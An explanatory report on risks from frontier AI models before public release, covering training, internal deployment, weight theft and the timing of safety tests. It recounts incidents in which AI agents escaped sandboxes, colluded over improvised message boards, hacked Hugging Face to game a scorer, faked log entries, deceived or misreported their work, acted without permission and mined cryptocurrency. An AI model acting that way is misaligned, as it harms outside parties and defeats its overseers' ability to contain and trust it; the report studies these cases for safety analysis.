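# Risks from AI models before release: training runs, internal use and stolen weights

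## What happens to an AI model between training and release?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developing one takes months. For most of that time, the company has a working model that nobody outside can use and that outsiders often don't know exists. The company trains, copies and tests the model and, increasingly, uses it for its own work. A model with access to tools can act on computers that its developer never meant it to touch. Employees can misuse the model, it can misbehave while doing their work, and someone can steal a copy. Companies have usually run their main safety tests shortly before release, so these risks arise partly before anyone has the results.

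Release means making a model available to people or organisations outside the company that built it. Developers go through much the same stages before release, though the stages overlap and repeat. For example, staff may be using one version while another is still in training.

### Training

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage. The model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It gets a passage and guesses what comes next, and the training software then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. These numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. To compare models trained with different methods, developers often measure training runs in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

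During pre-training, the model can reach almost nothing. It takes in data and outputs predictions, with no connection to a browser or a command line. Only the engineers who run the training computers and people with access to the company's stored checkpoints can reach the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some point during training. Engineers save checkpoints so that a hardware fault doesn't wipe out weeks of work, and so that they can compare the model with earlier versions. Each checkpoint is a complete model that someone could run, so a company holds many versions of a system long before it has a product.

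In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as fixing a fault in a program or finding a fact online. Software scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks require tools, so this is the first stage at which the model acts on anything. Many copies of it do so at once, mostly with no person watching live. Developers run the attempts in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what the model can reach. What it can reach in practice depends on how well the sandbox is set up.

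Later training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, but developers keep "helpful-only" versions that lack the released product's refusals. Testers want these versions because they learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the dangerous thing. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which had helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard version during training. Companies also use such versions for ordinary research and development, where an unrestricted model is more valuable to them, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Only insiders can reach the least restricted versions, so preventing misuse depends on how trustworthy those insiders are and how good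 the company's security is.

### Internal use

Internal use is any use of a model for practical work inside the company that built it. Much of the literature uses the term "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and generating value. This distinction is hard to apply in an AI company, where the valuable task is often research on the next model. Delaney and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, which includes internal versions of released models when those versions have extra abilities or fewer safety filters.

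Before release, employees can have more control over a model than customers do later, and the model can have access to company systems that no outside customer gets. Customers reach a released model through an interface that meters and logs requests and allows few changes. Employees may be able to rewrite an internal model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and other AI systems may call on it with little human involvement. Kwon and Casper list the model's own access as including read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models and the staff who use them often have access to security controls, safety evaluation systems and the weights themselves.

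Anthropic already uses agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) on a large scale internally. About 30,000 were running at the same time on its busiest internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic says a monitoring system checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. Some of the agents presumably run on publicly available models, so the figure is not a count of agents running on unreleased ones.

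### Release tests and release

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Delaney and colleagues describe a trial on virology protocols that Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview. It compared people who had a helpful-only snapshot of the model with people who had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI help. The important result is the difference between the groups. That result also depends on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Poor instructions or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless.

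Companies compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Some policies then ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Even people with good access can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

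These evaluations have usually been release tests, meaning safety evaluations done shortly before release, typically on the final or a near-final checkpoint. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations. METR dated its report on GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and its report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the days those models came out. Its report on Claude 3.7 came more than a month after release. The testing happens only a little earlier than the report. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch. Critics think this is too late, since the company has had a working model for much longer.

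In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. A more concrete example is the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they planned to release them.

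A release can be limited to a small group. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. With most commercial models, customers buy a service and the company keeps the weights. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone with the hardware can then run or alter the model. Either way, a released model can reach whatever its users connect it to.

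### How long models stay inside

Mythos Preview is the recent case with the clearest dates. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access and release separately on a chart of the company's programmers' output. The weights existed as checkpoints before 24 February, so they could have been stolen over a longer period than the 42 days in which staff had access to the model before its announcement.

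OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues think this internal-only period has since become shorter, and they cite the three weeks that METR, an outside tester, had with GPT-5. That evidence is weak because, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a note, OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

A later case points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and learned of three recent unreleased models, which its report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 2 was still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, at least three months after its training ended. That is about twice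 the Mythos Preview interval, though the two intervals are measured from different events. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022. Some models are never released, and Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that this would become more common, because a company that can use a model to speed up its own research has a reason not to share it with competitors. There are too few dated cases to claim a trend in either direction.

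### How far ahead the internal models are

Comparing an unreleased model's ability with that of public models requires a common scale, because the length of the wait for release doesn't show how much better the model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the number of benchmarks at 37. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed results. Models can therefore be compared even if nobody has run them on the same tests. The points have no natural meaning, so a gap in points is informative only when compared with the usual yearly gain.

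Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, which mixes public benchmarks with internal ones. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns. On this scale Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Reading the company's graph by eye, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. The difference of 8 points corresponds to roughly six months of progress at the old rate. For some part of the six weeks before 7 April, then, Anthropic's staff may have been working with a model about half a year ahead of the company's best public one. (The early version that they had in February may have scored lower than the one Anthropic announced.)

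METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) extends this comparison to the newer unreleased models. Its main chart plots AECI scores over time and shows the internal models as separate points. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the internal models' scores don't fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, though the public models' scores alone could be read that way.

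Faster growth also changes how much time a gap in points represents. To convert one, divide it by the yearly gain and multiply by 12. For the 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview:

- At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, the gap is 12 × 8 / 15.5, or a little over six months.
- At 1.9 times that rate (about 29.5 points a year), it is a little over three months.
- METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, which gives anything from about two to four months.

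The 8 points are a rough estimate, read from a graph by eye. A single pair of models is also weak evidence of the usual gap, which should be widest just before a release and narrow when the model comes out. The scale has problems too. METR's growth estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The best models are now near the top score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which cover only well-specified tasks and not the whole of research work. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but conceded that the company "redacted a lot", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly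 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR measures models from more than one company by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models in February and March 2026 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate and judged that the best internal models were likely at 16 hours or more. The range around the public figure is 5 to 61 hours, so this comparison shows very little. The difference is clearer at an 80% success rate, where public models were at about an hour and a half, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, and internal models were at 3 to 4 hours. This suggests that the internal models could reliably handle tasks at least twice as long, although METR's estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version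 of Mythos Preview is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

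## Why might a test at release come too late?

A test shortly before release can only prevent harm that would have come after it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that some of the worst risks start earlier. According to METR, company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had concentrated on checking models, and the security around them, before the public got access. So had three outside evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR itself.

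### METR's argument

METR compares AI models with ordinary products that are tested before sale. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for parts that a child could choke on, and run clinical trials of medical devices. Testing before sale works for these products because the main danger is to customers, who aren't exposed to it until the product is sold. METR accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or from mass adoption.

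Even at release, product safety standards fit general-purpose models only loosely, because they start from a product's intended use and likely users, and a general-purpose model has no short list of either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that methods for anticipating misuse of such systems are still immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions and the tools someone connects to it.

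METR's main objection is that a company can endanger outsiders just by holding a powerful model or using it internally. It describes three ways this could happen.

Someone could steal the weights, or the technical secrets needed to train a similar model, before release and use them to do harm. Account checks and filters on the company's public service wouldn't stop the thief, who would run the copy elsewhere. A test at release does little to prevent this, whatever its result. By the time the test shows that a model is dangerous, the company has already been storing it for some time, and it could have been stolen.

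METR also warns that an employee could misuse a model before its release, for ideological or practical reasons. It adds that society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the same worry about concentrated power and notes that companies have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. METR's point about insiders applies only if the test comes after internal use has begun. A company that ran the same test before giving staff access would largely answer it.

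The last risk is misbehaviour by the model itself. An AI agent pursuing goals that nobody intended could sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR thought this could happen even during training. It cited no real incident in January 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, during a safety test. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models with a key role was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

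METR then compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology. Society requires people who work on either to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything, and METR wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. The comparison is good on the main point, since a dangerous virus can leak from a laboratory whatever the laboratory plans to do with it. It is weaker in that a virologist usually knows which organism is in the freezer, so safety rules can name it, while an AI company doesn't know what a new model can do until it has tested the model or made a good forecast. Strict security for dangerous models therefore needs early testing to identify them. METR asks for both, with tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

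METR argues that secrecy makes this worse because the public bears a risk without knowing of it or agreeing to it. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who don't know that such a model exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to distrust the pictures they see. METR concedes that secrecy also gives some protection, since thieves may not know what there is to steal.

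### What a company can undo

METR notes in a footnote that a company can end misuse through its public service by withdrawing the model, and can end the risks from internal use by stopping its staff from using it. But stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the company still has whatever it has trained so far. Publishing the weights, which METR doesn't discuss there, is even harder to reverse.

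| Activity | What stopping it removes | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the model as a public service | Further misuse by customers | Staff can still misuse the model, and thieves can still take the weights |
| Using the model internally | Further misuse by staff, and misbehaviour while the model does company work | Thieves can still take the weights, and any bad code or data the model produced stays until someone finds it |
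| Training the model | Further gains in ability, and misbehaviour during training tasks | Thieves can still take any saved checkpoint |
| Publishing the weights | New downloads from the company | Everyone who already has a copy can keep running it |

METR calls training "much less reversible" than use. That is right in practice, because a company that has spent months and a great deal of money on a model's weights will usually want to keep them. But the company can delete them, and if nobody has taken a copy by then, deletion ends the risk of theft. Deactivating a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, isn't necessarily the same as erasing it. If the weights are still in storage, the risk of theft depends on how well the company guards them.

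### Objections to the argument

One objection is that insiders are few and the company has vetted them. This seems decisive for everyday misuse such as fraud or harassment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees and 500 million users. Release multiplies the number of people with access by 100,000. For employees to pose as much total risk as users, the average employee would have to be 100,000 times as dangerous as the average user, counting both the chance of misuse and the harm done, which is implausible for this kind of misuse.

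Internal use can pose a risk of catastrophic misuse because some employees can use helpful-only versions of the model, which customers never get. As the safeguards on the public product improve, people who don't face them account for a larger share of the remaining risk. That risk can therefore be significant even if few people have this access.

The number of insiders also has little to do with theft by outsiders or with the model's own behaviour. A background check on an engineer doesn't cover the agents the engineer starts, and Anthropic alone has run tens of thousands of agents at once. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal use is "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its best model today shapes the systems that everyone else gets later. OpenAI describes one way this could go wrong in safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model doing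 research could alter test results or produce unsuitable training data. The work might look normal, pass review and weaken the safety of later models.

Another objection is that a company can cut off internal access more easily than public access. METR largely agrees that internal use is reversible, and OpenAI has since made it easier to reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI took three steps before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool. It assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Assessing a model before wider internal use is close to what METR had asked for.

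A company still has to notice a problem before it can cut anything off. When a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is faster than a typical product recall, but software can take many actions a minute. Companies also have reasons to hesitate before switching a model off, because customers complain when a service disappears and the company's own research may depend on the model.

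The best objection to the view that a test at release comes too late is that release multiplies both users and attackers. METR doesn't dispute this. It says release tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and calls them likely "necessary" but "insufficient" on their own. OpenAI's November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why they matter. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests because of the model's hacking abilities, although this hinders some legitimate security research. Such limits matter far more once the public has the model. Release also lets rivals train their own models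 on its answers (distillation), and OpenAI strengthened its protections against that too.

None of this makes the earlier risks smaller. It is a reason to keep the release test, and METR never proposed dropping it.

The most practical objection is that early tests compete with release tests for the same people and computers. Testing capacity is scarce. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said they had days with a model where they used to have weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. One evaluation company, EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder hacking test and found that doing it responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If every checkpoint needed a full set of such tests, the release test would probably be worse.

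But some of the scarcity comes from the companies' own choices. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A company could give access weeks earlier without anyone training more evaluators. METR also proposed putting additional effort into earlier testing, security and disclosure "instead of more pre-deployment testing". The objection is therefore strong against testing everything twice, but fairly weak against doing some of the testing earlier.

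Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, goes further than METR. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) will already do damage in training or internal tests. This seems too strong as a general claim. Release is still the most important barrier against misuse by customers, and the Hugging Face attack provides little evidence of how common that misuse would be without release tests. Chan doubts that earlier testing is enough. He thinks that it helps, as do tighter sandboxes and monitoring, but that the basic difficulty of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container remains.

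### The release that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it dropped the release because of the model's results in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

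These faults are worse together, because a user who reads an agent's report to check that it stayed within its instructions won't find out that it overstepped if the report is wrong. OpenAI's decision kept such an agent away from the customers of two widely used products, but it also meant holding back a more persistent model the day before the company's developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Customers already had a recent model, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

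Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did much less about the risks in METR's argument. OpenAI had already trained the model, so someone could have stolen its weights. Researchers had found the faults by running the model, and a badly contained test could have done damage before anyone discussed a release. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the base model (the version before the later rounds of training), because it hoped to make future GPT-6 models by putting it through further reinforcement learning, as the Wall Street Journal reported in a passage that thezvi quotes. And holding back Astra could do nothing about the incident eight days earlier, when a different model, still in training, reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded to that incident by pausing training of its most capable systems, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New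 Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standard for models released to customers. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports Jain's remark that this standard is particularly high, so OpenAI could apply a lower one to models used inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He is probably right, which limits how much the case proves. Customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve the model. It may not have the same commercial reason when the people at risk are outsiders who will never buy the product.

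OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after abandoning its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, though it may be milder. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers, whether the test is run at release or months earlier.

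## What has gone wrong during training and testing?

In reinforcement learning with tools, unlike in pre-training, the model acts while it is still learning. It writes a command, software runs the command in the sandbox, and the model sees the result and writes the next one. The scorer, usually another program, grades the attempt only once it is over, when any harm has already happened. Training can make a harmful action rarer, but mostly by using attempts in which the model took that action.

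Developers also often give a sandboxed model limited access to outside resources, because a programming task may require software packages and a research task may require web pages. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes sandboxes that could fetch packages from an internal store and, for some tasks, view web content through a controlled service. If a developer secures such a route poorly, an unfinished model can reach real systems. It may do so from many sandboxes, because large training systems can run tens of thousands of them at once.

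Tests of dangerous capabilities use the same kind of set-up as training runs, and at OpenAI they used the same infrastructure, so they can go wrong in much the same ways.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. This happened during ExploitGym, a routine test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must break in through that specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

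One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model used by only a small number of OpenAI staff. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first called it a "pre-release" model, but OpenAI wrote in its August report that it never intended to release the model.

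OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose. It ran the test without its classifiers, the filters that normally block high-risk hacking requests, because they would have interfered with the tasks. The agents also had neither the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products nor the automatic review of risky actions that it recommends to customers. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow.

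At OpenAI's request, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the public internet. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

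The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the server processes that handle datasets), and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained internal credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used an account at another company as storage, and broke into a server that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never took effect.

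Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different problem, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, when they found credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI might have taken much longer to work out what its agents had done.

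Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs and failed to act. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal package store. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. Staff took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

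### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online instead of doing the tasks as intended. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

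The attack probably began with broken tasks. ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included programs that nobody can break into through the specified flaw, and they estimate that these make up 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. Even so, a difference this large suggests that broken tasks played a part.

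Within hours of the first messages, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They were looking for a general way to fool that check, and thought material on Hugging Face from other ExploitGym runs might contain clues. OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

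This account of the agents' motive seems better than OpenAI's because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. Better protection for the answer key might have stopped the agents if they had mainly been looking for answers, but it would have done little if they were looking for information about the scorer.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before it acts). That was far too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to favour the agents they were reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, although all the cases the investigators found were small and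 obvious experiments. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

It is hard to call the attack an innocent misunderstanding. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and their chain of thought shows that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the result to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, which may explain some of this willingness to help.

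### How training encouraged the behaviour

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent couldn't open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, and it tried and failed to get out of its sandbox. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and from 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May agents in training used the credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository there, though OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

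Reinforcement learning then made agents more likely to use whatever methods had worked, because the scorer checked only the result. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

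OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

A hole in a training environment can therefore still cause trouble after someone closes it. The agents that set up a new way to exchange messages on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The model had plausibly learned to look for such things. This doesn't prove that the holes caused the attack, since a capable model without that history might have found them too, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board. Similar behaviour has been reported outside OpenAI's sandboxes. eSecurity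 Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes OpenAI agents posting on an outside wiki in June, and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### The training incident of 20 September

Two months after the Hugging Face attack, and after OpenAI had improved its security, another agent escaped containment, this time acting alone and during training. It ran on an internal research model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Its task was to use biographical clues to find information about the author of a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search and did not intend it to have access to the live internet.

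Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report of what followed. The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and looked for the answer in a copy of that benchmark. When this failed, it tested its network access and eventually reached a public chatbot outside the company. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France to test the connection, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked about ways to reach more of the internet.

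A few questions to a chatbot do little harm in themselves. The incident is more worrying because OpenAI had wrongly assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said that its scoring already penalised this behaviour correctly, but a penalty comes only after an attempt, so it can't replace a working sandbox. OpenAI abandoned training that model.

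### Alibaba's ROME agent

Alibaba had a similar problem while training ROME, an agent for programming and other work with tools. Its cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning, and the team found from the training records that they coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code.

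The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or needed to complete them. The team called the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools and later created extra training data to teach the model to behave more safely.

That explanation is less convincing than OpenAI's explanation of its own incidents. It makes sense that training would encourage an agent to steal answers, because that raises its score, but mining cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent fix a program. The matching times are good evidence that ROME took the actions, but they don't explain why. The case confirms that the problem isn't limited to one company or to hacking tests, and that a team can start by looking for a human intruder when its own model is the cause.

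### How the dated cases compare

The cases with clear dates all come from OpenAI. This is partly because of how much the company has published, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's models behave worse than other companies' models. In one case, which happened during internal use rather than training or testing, an unreleased model posted benchmark results publicly on GitHub after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI took at least 10 weeks to disclose that case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI first described the agents' message board in a talk on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

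| Case (2026) | Training, test or other use | Released or unreleased model | Outside harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards and internet access, May | Training | Unreleased | Agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and created a repository | About 12 weeks for the message boards |
| Results posted on GitHub | Internal use | Unreleased | None known | At least 10 weeks |
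| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Test | Mostly unreleased, with some agents on a released model | Agents broke into production systems and took private code, data and credentials | 8 days after the attack ended |
| Attack on OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | Test | Unreleased | None known | At most 17 days |
| Questions to an outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | Unreleased | None known beyond the unauthorised contact | At most 6 days |

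The delays were of different kinds. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the connection, so for most of that delay it didn't know it was involved. In May, one of its teams had seen some of the activity within about two weeks of the first message, but the public heard nothing until August. The Hugging Face attack did the most harm, and OpenAI disclosed its part fairly quickly, probably because another company had already made the attack public.

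### Why a test can itself cause harm

Good elicitation means removing whatever holds a model back, including filters and short time limits. OpenAI removed the filters and let some agents reason at length, which made the test more informative but also more dangerous. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

Testing models earlier, as METR and others recommend, carries its own risk. A company that tests a model three months before release learns about the danger sooner, but it also runs a less finished model with its safeguards off. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face attack was like a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test and had no chance to prepare for it.

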